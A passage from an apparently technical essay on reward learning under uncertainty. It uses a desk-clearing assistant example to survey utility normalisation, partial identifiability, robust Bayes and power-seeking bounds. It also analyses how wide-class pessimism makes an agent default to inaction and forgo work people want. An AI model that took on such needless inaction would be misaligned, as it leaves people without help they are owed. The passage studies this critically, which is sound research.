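Even if there is a true scale, on which a unit means the same for both possible owners, the assistant cannot find it from the choices it has seen, because choices between gambles do not show how strongly one possible owner feels compared with another. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses the same problem for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. According to the "arbitrary unit" argument, if a theory consists only of a ranking of gambles, it is meaningless to compare the size of its units with those of another theory. The book answers that people make such comparisons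 all the time. For example, we understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. We can also understand the claim that a careful owner would mind losing the papers more than a tidy owner would mind the mess.

### Putting utility functions on a common scale

Without a true scale, the simplest convention is to give every utility function the same range, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Our rule that the owner's two weights add up to 1 is already a convention of this kind, because utility falls by w + (1−w) = 1 for every owner between a perfect desk and an untidy one with all its important papers lost.

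We could also take the range over only the available actions. At q = 0.35, their expected utilities span 0.18 for the careful owner and 0.595 for the tidy owner. Dividing by these ranges enlarges the careful owner's regrets relative to the tidy owner's by a factor of 3.3, so the minimax regret choice is to box the papers. But with this convention, even a dominated option can change the choice. If we remove the option of leaving the papers, the ranges become 0.125 and 0.175, the factor falls to 1.4, and the minimax regret choice is to discard half.

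This dependence on the available options is one of four objections in Sepielli's *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013). The others are that equalizing ranges can produce inconsistent values, can lead to dominated courses of action, and is arbitrary. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that any method of this type that rescales for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to set the scale once, over all the options an agent might ever face, but concede that this is much harder in practice.

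Giving every theory the same range causes problems even when the scale is fixed. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory that forbids all lies and puts nearly every action at one of two levels, permissible or forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the strict theory were only 0.000001%. A two-level theory has its whole range at stake in nearly every choice between a permissible and a forbidden action, while other theories have only a small part of theirs at stake.

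MacAskill and colleagues therefore propose giving every utility function the same variance, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their mean. They aim for "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories have equal influence on decisions. A two-level theory has a large variance for its range, so equalising variance shrinks its range relative to that of a theory with a few extreme values. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) summarises one of their arguments, which is that equal variance makes each utility function equally likely to change which option comes out best if nobody knows much about the others.

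The main objection to equal variance is that it depends on how we count the options. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong points out that adding a copy of an option changes the variance but not the range. Details that make no difference under any candidate, such as a slight change in the colour of a distant star, can also change the variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, scaling candidates to a common range is the only one of five methods that passes all of Armstrong's formal tests, although he calls it crude.

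Under equal variance, a dominated option can also change the choice in the desk example. At q = 0.35, equal variance enlarges the careful owner's regrets relative to the tidy owner's by a factor of 3.4 if leaving the papers is an option, and by 1.4 if it is not. Removing that option therefore again moves the minimax regret choice from boxing to discarding half. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which applies equal variance to sequential problems, also reports a case in which an irrelevant option changes the choice.

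*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects equal variance for compromises between agents because it can leave one party worse off than no compromise would. This matters less for the assistant, since the careful and the tidy owner are two guesses about one person and cannot both lose out. But that also weakens the case for giving them equal say, because the assistant doesn't owe fairness to a guess. If one possible owner would hardly care what happens to the desk, equal variance keeps the assistant from taking that into account.

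The remaining approach is to find something that all the candidates value equally. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of two forms of utilitarianism that agree about people, but only one of which also counts animals. It is natural to assume that saving a human life is worth the same on both. For the desk, we could assume that both possible owners value tidiness equally and differ in how much they mind losing papers, which means dividing each utility function by w. The largest regret is then 0.36 for boxing, 0.55 for discarding half and 1.00 for discarding everything, so boxing the papers is the minimax regret choice.

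We could just as well assume that both owners mind losing papers to the same degree and differ in how much they like a tidy desk. We then divide by 1 − w, and the largest regret is 0.43 for discarding everything, 0.53 for discarding half and 0.83 for boxing. Minimax regret therefore selects discarding everything, whereas it selects discarding half when the weights add up to 1. The evidence about the owner is the same under all three conventions and doesn't favour any of them.

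A shared baseline can also give one candidate nearly all the influence. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the policy gains 6 billion units on the total view and loses half a unit on the average view. Someone maximising expected value would reject it only if they were more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader suggests giving $1 the same value under every theory, but admits that this may fail for theories in which money hardly matters. Fixing the value of tidiness would have the same effect for an owner with w = 0.01, because the weight on the papers would become 99 times the shared unit.

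Γ-maximin also needs a shared zero, an outcome that counts as equally good for every possible owner. If that outcome is throwing everything away and then needing it, we add 0.4 to the careful owner's utilities and subtract 0.4 from the tidy owner's, and Γ-maximin selects discarding everything. The table of expected utilities instead assigns 0 to leaving the papers alone, which is a more natural choice because it is what would happen without the assistant. Γ-maximin then selects the action with the largest improvement that the assistant can guarantee. With this zero, the units hardly matter, because Γ-maximin selects boxing the papers unless one unit for the careful owner counts for more than 28 times as much as one for the tidy owner.

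## What human feedback leaves undetermined

In the desk example, the range for the owner's weight on tidiness came from two past choices. Reward-learning systems usually have far more data, but they also end up with a class of reward functions. For many kinds of feedback, even unlimited data would not narrow the class to a single reward function. Statisticians call this partial identification.

### Demonstrations

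Suppose we watch someone follow a policy π and assume that no other policy would serve them better. Since a policy's value is d(π)·R, its expected visits to each state times their rewards, the person's reward function R must satisfy

d(π)·R ≥ d(π′)·R for every other policy π′.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of reward functions that pass such a test the feasible set. Each condition is linear in R, so the set is a convex cone, like the cone of improvements we used to bound w.

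There are usually too many policies to check one by one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first description of the whole set, and it needs only one condition per state and action. Label the actions so that the person takes action a₁ in every state, and let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. With a discount factor γ, the values of the states satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it, followed by a return to it, has a higher value. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the person does, so this condition reduces to P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Substituting for V gives

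(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

A reward of zero in every state always fits, because it makes the left side zero. Every policy is optimal under this reward, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Any constant reward also fits, as does any positive multiple of a reward function that fits.

For example, suppose a house is tidy tomorrow if its owner tidies today and messy otherwise, and the owner tidies every day. The conditions then reduce to R(tidy) ≥ R(messy). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this inequality, as do 1,000 and 0, or 5 and 4.99. Watching the owner tidy for another year would not help us choose between them.

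Occasional lapses would help show how much the owner values tidiness. If the owner follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, hardly discounts the future, and skips the tidying on 27% of days, a tidy day must be worth about 1 more than a messy one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function each kind of data cannot reveal, even in unlimited amounts. Demonstrations by a perfect planner cannot reveal any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. With a Boltzmann demonstrator and a known β, only two kinds of change remain undetectable.

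One undetectable change to the reward is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole sequence, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 5 while the owner holds an object and 0 otherwise. Picking something up then adds 4.5 to the reward, each further step of holding it subtracts 0.5, and putting it down subtracts 5. If the owner holds the object for one extra step, the discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0, so we cannot tell from behaviour whether the owner enjoys picking things up. The other undetectable change, redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same.

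Economists who study sequences of choices encountered the shaping problem earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result partly to econometrics work from 2002, and describes how both econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning get a unique answer by adding a normalisation. The normalisation picks one reward function from the feasible set by convention, so it adds no evidence about what the person wants.

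### Comparisons

The usual model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. A person who sees two sequences of behaviour, with total rewards G₁ and G₂, prefers the first with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

The logarithm of the odds is β(G₁ − G₂), so with unlimited comparisons we can work out β times the difference in reward between any two sequences that people compare. We learn nothing about whatever cancels out of the difference. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to that prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so a language model's reward function has an arbitrary zero for each prompt.

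The unit is arbitrary as well, because doubling every reward and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting β to 1 defines the unit by how consistently the person chooses, so that when two options differ by 1 in reward, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. Minimax regret requires a common scale, and this one is fair only if equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. A hurried owner and a patient one with the same values would get different units because they would not choose equally consistently.

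In the desk example, the weights add up to 1, but an unknown β can still leave them undetermined. Suppose the owner can lose half of a set of important papers for a gain of 0.5 in tidiness, and refuses 73% of the time. If w is the weight on tidiness, then β(0.5 − w) = 1, which fits both w = 0.3 with β = 5 and w = 0.4 with β = 10. Offering a gain of 0.7 in tidiness for the loss of 30% of the papers would distinguish these cases, because the owner would accept half the time in the first and 73% of the time in the second. The comparison works only if the owner is equally reliable on both offers, so that β is the same.

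Skalse and colleagues show that the information in human comparisons depends heavily on the form of the noise. If β is known and people compare sequences of any length, including single steps, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. If people compare only complete sequences, some potential shaping remains undetectable. Error-free comparisons are less informative because they give only the order of the sequences. That order stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive number, and in some environments it also stays the same under much larger distortions of the reward function. A person who never errs can therefore reveal less about the reward than one who errs exactly as the model assumes, which is a reason to distrust precise estimates that depend on the assumed noise.

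### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same choice. For example, knowing that the house owner preferred the careful policy to the fast one was enough to choose between those two policies again, but not to decide about the cupboard.

According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds of data leave only harmless ambiguity if the agent computes an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain results. For example, knowing that a diner ranks a decent meal between an excellent one and a bad one does not tell us which gambles between the excellent and bad meals the diner would accept over the decent one. Skalse and colleagues also warn that real training often stops short of an optimal policy, and then the ranking of the other policies matters too.

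Ambiguity about the reward function that is harmless in one environment can be serious in another. Suppose a vase placed on a shaky shelf stays up half the time, and our data show only that putting it there is worth 1 on average. Two reward functions that fit the data are 2 if the vase stays and 0 if it falls, and −10 if it stays and 12 if it falls. If the owner mends the shelf so that the vase stays up 90% of the time, putting it there is worth 1.8 under the first function and −7.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data cannot rule out redistributing reward among an action's outcomes while keeping its average the same, the learned reward could give the action any expected value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones.

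This result requires rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but this assumes that putting a vase on a shelf is worth the same however often it falls. Potential shaping is less worrying because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

Data from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies demonstrators who choose with a particular kind of randomness. A learner can recover their reward function up to a constant from their behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Watching the owner before and after the shelf is mended would provide a little of this kind of data.

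Lazzati and Metelli measure how much harm the remaining ambiguity can do. Their method picks the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. When the output is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the best policy, this is minimax regret. In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the learner must estimate how much more she values one driving policy than another. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible set still allows any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. The method estimates the difference as the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most methods instead use an arbitrary member of the feasible set, which could be wrong by 1.64.

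### Values or mistakes

All these results assume that we know how people err. If we are wrong about that, more data will not remove the resulting error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows something similar when a learner has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals. More comparisons reduce part of the error in the learned reward, but not the part caused by a wrong model of the hidden facts.

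Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn without assuming anything about how people err. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. A pair fits if p(R) is the policy we observe. Every reward function has a planner that fits, such as one that returns the observed policy whatever the reward function, so we could not rule out any reward function even if we knew exactly what a person would do in every situation. Whatever policy an agent then follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

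When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy regardless. Another gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take, with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. Every pair also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person has the opposite values and always fails to achieve them. An owner who boxes the papers could value them, or could want to be rid of them and choose badly every time.

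Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair would have to describe every bias precisely. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions.

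The conjecture is the weakest step. A full account of human biases would be long, but so would any full account of human behaviour, and the shortest one might well include the values and biases that produced the behaviour. Similar reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since a law that simply lists everything that has ever happened would "explain" it all, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide there. The comparison is imperfect because a theory that only predicts behaviour can split it into values and errors in any way that works, while an assistant needs to separate the values from the errors. The mirror images are a problem even if the conjecture is false.

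We can exclude the mirror images by assuming that people do better than the worst possible choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because we cannot derive them from observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Robust Bayes also needs such assumptions. If the class contains the opposite of every utility function in it, no action dominates any other, because whatever is better under one function is worse under its opposite. A weak assumption may be enough for some purposes. For example, if we assume only that the owner picks the better of two options more often than the worse one, then refusing the offer 73% of the time implies that w is below 0.5, whatever β is. But this assumption is false if a bias makes the owner choose the worse option most of the time.

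### People without a settled ranking

Some people have no complete ranking of the options, but developers who collect comparisons usually require an answer anyway. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a rational person forced to answer can look like someone who makes random mistakes.

In their model, a person has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, which may disagree about options x and y. When forced to choose, the person weights ν₁ by λ and ν₂ by 1 − λ and picks the option with the higher total. The weight varies from one choice to the next, following a Beta distribution with mean m and a strength s that is larger when the weight varies less. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the advantage of x over y under each utility function. The person picks x when λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂ is positive. For large s,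 the Beta distribution is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation τ = √(m(1 − m)/s), so the probability of picking x is approximately

Φ( [mΔ₁ + (1 − m)Δ₂] / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. An ordinary model of noisy choice has the same form, with one utility function in the numerator and a constant in the denominator. Here the apparent noise depends on the options, and is large when the two utility functions pull in opposite directions.

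Suppose the desk's owner is torn between the careful view (w = 0.3) and the tidy view (w = 0.7), with q = 0.35. Compared with boxing, discarding everything is 0.125 worse on the careful view and 0.175 better on the tidy view. If m = 0.5 and s = 25, then τ = 0.1, and the owner discards the papers about 80% of the time. The owner always prefers boxing the papers to leaving them, because boxing is better on both views. A learner that assumes a single utility function would treat the 20% of choices to box rather than discard as mistakes, when they reflect the owner's concern for the papers.

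We can test for this by raising the stakes. If we double Δ₁ and Δ₂, the factor of 2 cancels and the owner still discards the papers 80% of the time. Under the ordinary model with constant noise, the figure would rise to about 95%. However, the result depends on a weight that varies. An owner who always keeps the papers when in doubt would look perfectly consistent, so forced choices would hide the conflict.

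Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people keep both options in a comparison, using a form of either maximality or E-admissibility. A learner can estimate several utility functions at once from such answers, and asking more questions should not reduce them to one.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add "incomparable" as a fourth answer when people compare two options, alongside preferring the first, preferring the second and finding them equally good. In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, this answer becomes more likely as the advantages on different objectives spread further apart. The fourth answer makes learning harder. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that handles extreme cases sensibly can have a convex loss function, so fitting may stop at a solution that is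 only locally best. Designers must also specify the number of objectives.

### Building the class

The most direct method turns each answer into a linear constraint and keeps the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to learn how people weigh the goals of a transplant system, such as survival after the operation, deaths on the waiting list and equity. Participants compared outcomes for the whole system. Earlier studies asked which of two patients should come first, which mixed people's goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. If someone prefers outcome x to outcome y, the weights w must satisfy (x − y)·w ≥ −δ, where δ is a margin for error. Each answer rules out some weights, and the diameter of the remaining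 set measures the uncertainty that is left. A second procedure then narrows the weights further, for a total of about 40 questions per person.

Zilberstein and colleagues combined the results into one utility function and optimised a policy for it. That policy achieved 95% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A robust agent could instead keep the whole region of weights that remains after the cuts.

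The margin matters because people contradict themselves. Suppose we ask the desk's owner 20 times whether to give up half the papers for a gain of 0.5 in tidiness, and the owner refuses 15 times and accepts 5 times. Without a margin, refusing implies that w is at most 0.5 and accepting implies that it is at least 0.5, so we would conclude that w is exactly 0.5 even though the owner's answers conflict. A margin also widens the class of reward functions. With δ = 0.05, the two choices that originally set the bounds on w give a range from 0.25 to 0.75. Discarding half the papers then no longer dominates leaving them, because it is worth −0.0375 when w = 0.25 and q = 0.6.

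A posterior credible set takes into account how often each answer occurs. The learner updates a prior, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and keeps a region that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. With a uniform prior on w and β = 5, the 15 refusals and 5 acceptances give a range for w of about 0.06 to 0.46. Benavoli and colleagues calculate such regions for whole utility functions. When the answers contain no errors and only rank the options, the prior sets the numerical scale of these regions, so a rule that compares utilities across the class would depend on the choice of prior.

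The credible set also depends on the model of error. With β = 10, the same 20 answers give a range from about 0.27 to 0.48. If we cannot tell which β is right, we can calculate a set for each and keep every reward function that appears in at least one, which here gives a range from 0.06 to 0.48. Lazzati and Metelli list feasible sets for several models of the demonstrator, including one who is perfect, one who falls short by at most a fixed amount and one who chooses with a certain kind of randomness. The learner should keep only the reward functions that fit every piece of feedback when all the feedback is reliable. But if there are competing models of error for the same feedback, it should keep any reward function that fits at least one model, because requiring a fit with every model would assume that they were all right at once.

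## How wide the class should be

Every guarantee in robust Bayes assumes that the class contains the right pair. The assistant's class contains values of w from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose the owner's true w is 0.1 and q is 0.6. Under minimax regret, the assistant discards half the papers and expects to fall at most 0.165 short of the best action, but it falls 0.255 short. Under Γ-maximin, it boxes the papers and expects a value of at least 0.18, but gets only 0.06.

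A wider class makes this kind of failure less likely but also weakens the guarantees. The table compares the original class with two wider ones. The first lets w take any value from 0 to 1. The second is the original class plus an owner who works best in a mess. This owner's utility is −0.5t − 0.5l if they need the papers and −0.5t if they do not.

| Class | Pairs of actions ranked, out of six | Best guaranteed utility | Smallest largest regret |
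|---|---|---|---|
| w from 0.3 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.18 (box) | 0.165 (discard half) |
| w from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 (box or leave) | 0.30 (discard half) |
| w from 0.3 to 0.7, plus the messy owner | 0 | 0 (leave) | 0.30 (box) |

Adding a single utility function to the class can leave every pair of actions unranked. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites tests from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

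### A no-free-lunch theorem

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a limit on what any policy can achieve when the class is very wide. The theorem uses *proportional regret*, the share of the attainable value that a policy loses. For a policy π and a reward function R, it is

(V*_R − V^π_R) / (V*_R − V^min_R),

where V^π_R is the value of π from the starting state, and V*_R and V^min_R are the highest and lowest values that any policy achieves from there. The best policy has a proportional regret of 0 and the worst has 1. If all policies are equally good, Turner sets it to 0. A new zero point or unit for R cancels out. In effect, this measure gives every reward function the same range over the available policies, so it still depends on which policies are available.

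Suppose the class contains a reward function R under which the choice of policy matters, and also contains −mR + b for some positive m and some b. By the theorem, every policy then has a proportional regret of at least one half under some member of the class. This is because −mR + b reverses the ranking of policies under R, so a policy that loses a share x of the attainable value under R loses a share 1 − x under −mR + b. The two shares add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half.

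Turner illustrates this with two states. For example, a robot could stay in the kitchen or the hall, or move between them. One reward function gives it 1 point per step in the kitchen, and the other gives 1 point per step in the hall. If the robot spends a share f of its time in the kitchen, its long-run average reward is f under the first function and 1 − f under the second. The best possible average is 1 and the worst is 0 under both, so the proportional regrets are 1 − f and f. A robot that alternates between the rooms loses half the attainable value under each function, and any other division of its time loses more than half under one of them.

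A class can meet the theorem's condition even if no one deliberately adds perverse values. If the reward of each state can be anywhere between a and b, then for every R in the class, a + b − R is also in the class. A designer who claims to know only the range of the rewards therefore has a class that is too wide. Armstrong and Mindermann's result on regret, which also involves a factor of one half, uses the same symmetry.

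The desk class with w from 0 to 1 avoids the problem, because none of its reward functions penalizes tidiness or rewards losing papers. Boxing never loses more than 40% of the attainable value in that class, but it can lose 55% if the messy owner's reward function is added. A class can therefore be large and still useful if its reward functions don't conflict too strongly.

Turner also shows that later correction can reduce the loss. If a supervisor can switch the agent to the best policy for the true reward function after t steps, and the agent can then return to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 20, this is about 18%. However, if the first step is an irreversible choice between two branches, later correction can't help an agent that picks the worse one.

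### How caution leads to inaction

When we measure each action by its gain over a reference action, Γ-maximin with a wide class tends to select the reference action. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why. The reference action always scores 0, and any other action has a worst case below 0 if it does worse than the reference action under even one reward function in the class. Γ-maximin therefore selects the reference action unless another action is better under every reward function. In the original desk class, it selects discarding everything, discarding half or boxing, whichever is the reference action.

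The wider the class, the more likely it is that at least one reward function in it rates a given action below doing nothing, which is the usual reference action. Suppose boxing loses one paper in a hundred. With w from 0.3 to 0.7, boxing is still worth at least 0.176 and Γ-maximin still selects it. With w from 0 to 1, its worst case is −0.006, so the assistant leaves the papers where they are. Minimax regret is less prone to favoring inaction because it also counts the benefits the agent misses by doing nothing.

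Doing nothing is safe only if the class correctly describes its consequences. Suppose rain is coming in through a window and will ruin any papers left on the desk. Leaving them is then the worst of the four actions, with a value of −(1−w)·q, which can be as low as −0.42. An assistant that values inaction at 0 by convention would miss this. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also notes that an agent can violate an ethical constraint by failing to act. An agent that cannot rank its options could instead ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley thinks none of these is ideal.

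### Calibrating the class

One way to set the width is with a credible set. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses models that predict both observations and rewards. It selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability reaches β, then applies Γ-maximin to the selected models.

A wide class can protect against disasters that nobody thought to describe. For a wide range of events that have never happened, the agent's models include one that matches the true model except that all rewards drop to 0 permanently once the event occurs. Data from before the event cannot distinguish this model from the true one, so it stays in the set if β is high enough. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or lets a human mentor choose.

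The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c·p), where p and c·p are the prior probabilities of the true model and the trap model. If p and c are both 0.01, β must be 0.999999 to bring this bound to 1%. Nobody knows p or c, and the result assumes that the true model is among the candidates.

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) sets the width without a prior. It estimates a set of weights from some of people's past decisions, then widens a region around that estimate until, for a chosen share of the remaining decisions, the region contains weights that would make the decision optimal. If the next decision comes from the same source, the region will contain such weights for it with at least the chosen probability. In simulations, compared with using a single estimate, robust decisions based on such regions reduced the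 average shortfall from the best decision by 20–30% in a route-planning problem and by 40–57% in a packing problem. Performance improved quickly as the chosen share rose to 50%, then levelled off or became slightly worse.

However, the region is designed to cover the weights behind people's choices, which may differ from the true weights. If everyone underestimates how often old papers turn out to matter, the region could be consistent with every decision and still exclude the true weights.

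Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, estimate two things for each possible width: how often the true outcome will fall outside the set, and how much the robust decision will lose compared with perfect hindsight. They leave the trade-off between the two to the person in charge. With n past cases, an average loss of ℓ and a largest possible loss of B, a cautious estimate is (nℓ + B)/(n + 1), which adds one imaginary case with loss B. For 99 cases with an average loss of 0.20 and a maximum of 1, this gives 0.208. The method needs past cases that resemble the next one and whose outcomes are known. A power grid operator can meet the second requirement because demand is eventually observed, but the assistant can't, because it never observes the owner's true w.

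### Other ways to limit the risk

Instead of calibrating the class, designers can limit how far the agent departs from a policy they know to be acceptable. In Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/n)·Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Q_i(s, a) is the best value the agent could still achieve under the i-th of n auxiliary reward functions after taking action a in state s. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and it made agents more careful in small test worlds even when the auxiliary functions were random. Discarding the papers would incur a penalty under any auxiliary function that requires them. But designers still have to choose λ, and the method assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. If rain is about to ruin the papers, saving them also counts as a departure.

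The acceptable policy can also be a person's. Cohen and Hutter's agent lets its mentor choose whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0, or when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's and it defers to the mentor less and less often, but there is no guarantee of how soon. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the acceptable policy is usually the language model before this training, and developers penalise the new model for moving far from it.

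A third idea is to subtract a fixed allowance for whatever the designers did not foresee. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) points out that an allowance can change the ranking of policies only if it differs between them. Subtracting 0.1 from all four desk actions, for example, leaves their ranking unchanged. If leaving the papers is exempt, Γ-maximin still chooses boxing when the allowance is below 0.18 and chooses leaving them when it is above. An allowance proportional to the share of papers lost would be more useful. With the even prior, an averaging assistant would switch from discarding everything to boxing once the allowance for losing all the papers exceeded 0.025. But designers can set such an allowance only if they know roughly where the surprises will be.

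Finally, the agent could accept any action whose value meets a threshold under every pair. In the original desk class, every action except discarding everything meets a threshold of 0, only boxing meets 0.1, and none meets 0.2. Which actions pass depends on the zero and unit of each utility function. Eckersley describes a rule based on probabilities, in which the agent takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise asks for help. With the even prior, discarding everything is best with probability 0.62 and boxing with probability 0.38, so the assistant would discard everything if the required margin were 0.2 and ask if it were 0.3. The rule does not depend on how bad a mistake would be.

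### Wrong weights and missing features

Robustness works well against an error inside the class, such as a wrong estimate of w when the true value is still in the range. It does not help if the owner cares about something that makes no difference to any reward function in the class. For example, if the owner would hate guests to read the papers, widening the range of w would not help, because no value of w represents that preference. If boxing leaves the papers in view and this lowers its value to the owner by 0.5, boxing may be worth as little as 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32.

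The class can protect against an unfamiliar feature if its reward functions give that feature different weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot whose designer wrote a reward function for a world of grass and dirt without thinking of lava. The robot treats this reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in that world. That world had no lava, so any weight on lava is consistent with the evidence, and a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava.

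In a harder test, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It could still avoid lava because the numbers for lava were unusual and some candidate reward functions penalised them. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because those labels could hide what made lava unusual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect the method to work well unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation to the true reward function.

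This robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, because it is cautious about anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Asking questions can reduce the reward lost to this caution. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) introduces new features over successive batches of environments and uses answers to questions to learn their value. The cautious planner received less reward than an averaging one while the reward function was uncertain, but both reached the best performance once they had learned it.

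People's behaviour can also show that a feature is missing. Suppose the owner comes home and puts a lid on the box. This changes neither the tidiness nor the number of papers lost, so no value of w explains it. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) estimates how well its known features explain a person's input and starts to learn a new feature when the fit is poor. In the simpler method of *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learns less from such input, which avoids wrong conclusions but does not add the missing feature.

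Both approaches depend on noticing the poor fit. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a class without the right feature may still explain the input fairly well, so that the error looks like slight noise. A more expressive class has more ways to fit the same behaviour, so widening the class can make a missing feature harder to detect.

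### The cost of hedging

An agent that forever hedges against values nobody holds may give up most of what people do want. This was one of Wei Dai's objections to agents with permanently blurred goals. Suppose the assistant clears 100 desks for a tidy owner with w = 0.7 and q = 0.1. Discarding everything each time is worth 67 in total, and boxing the papers is worth 42. If the class also includes the messy owner, an assistant that follows Γ-maximin leaves the papers every time and achieves nothing.

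Armstrong replied that a known loss is acceptable if it prevents a likely disaster. This supports boxing papers instead of discarding them, since the owner can still throw them away later, but it gives little support for leaving the desk alone because of the messy owner. Suppose that the only other possibility is the careful owner with w = 0.3, who gains the least from boxing, and that the two utility functions share a scale. Boxing is worth 0.18 to the careful owner and −0.3 to the messy one, so leaving the papers has the higher expected value only if the messy owner's probability exceeds 37.5%. If that probability is one in a thousand, leaving the papers gives up a gain of about 0.18 to avoid an expected loss of 0.0003.

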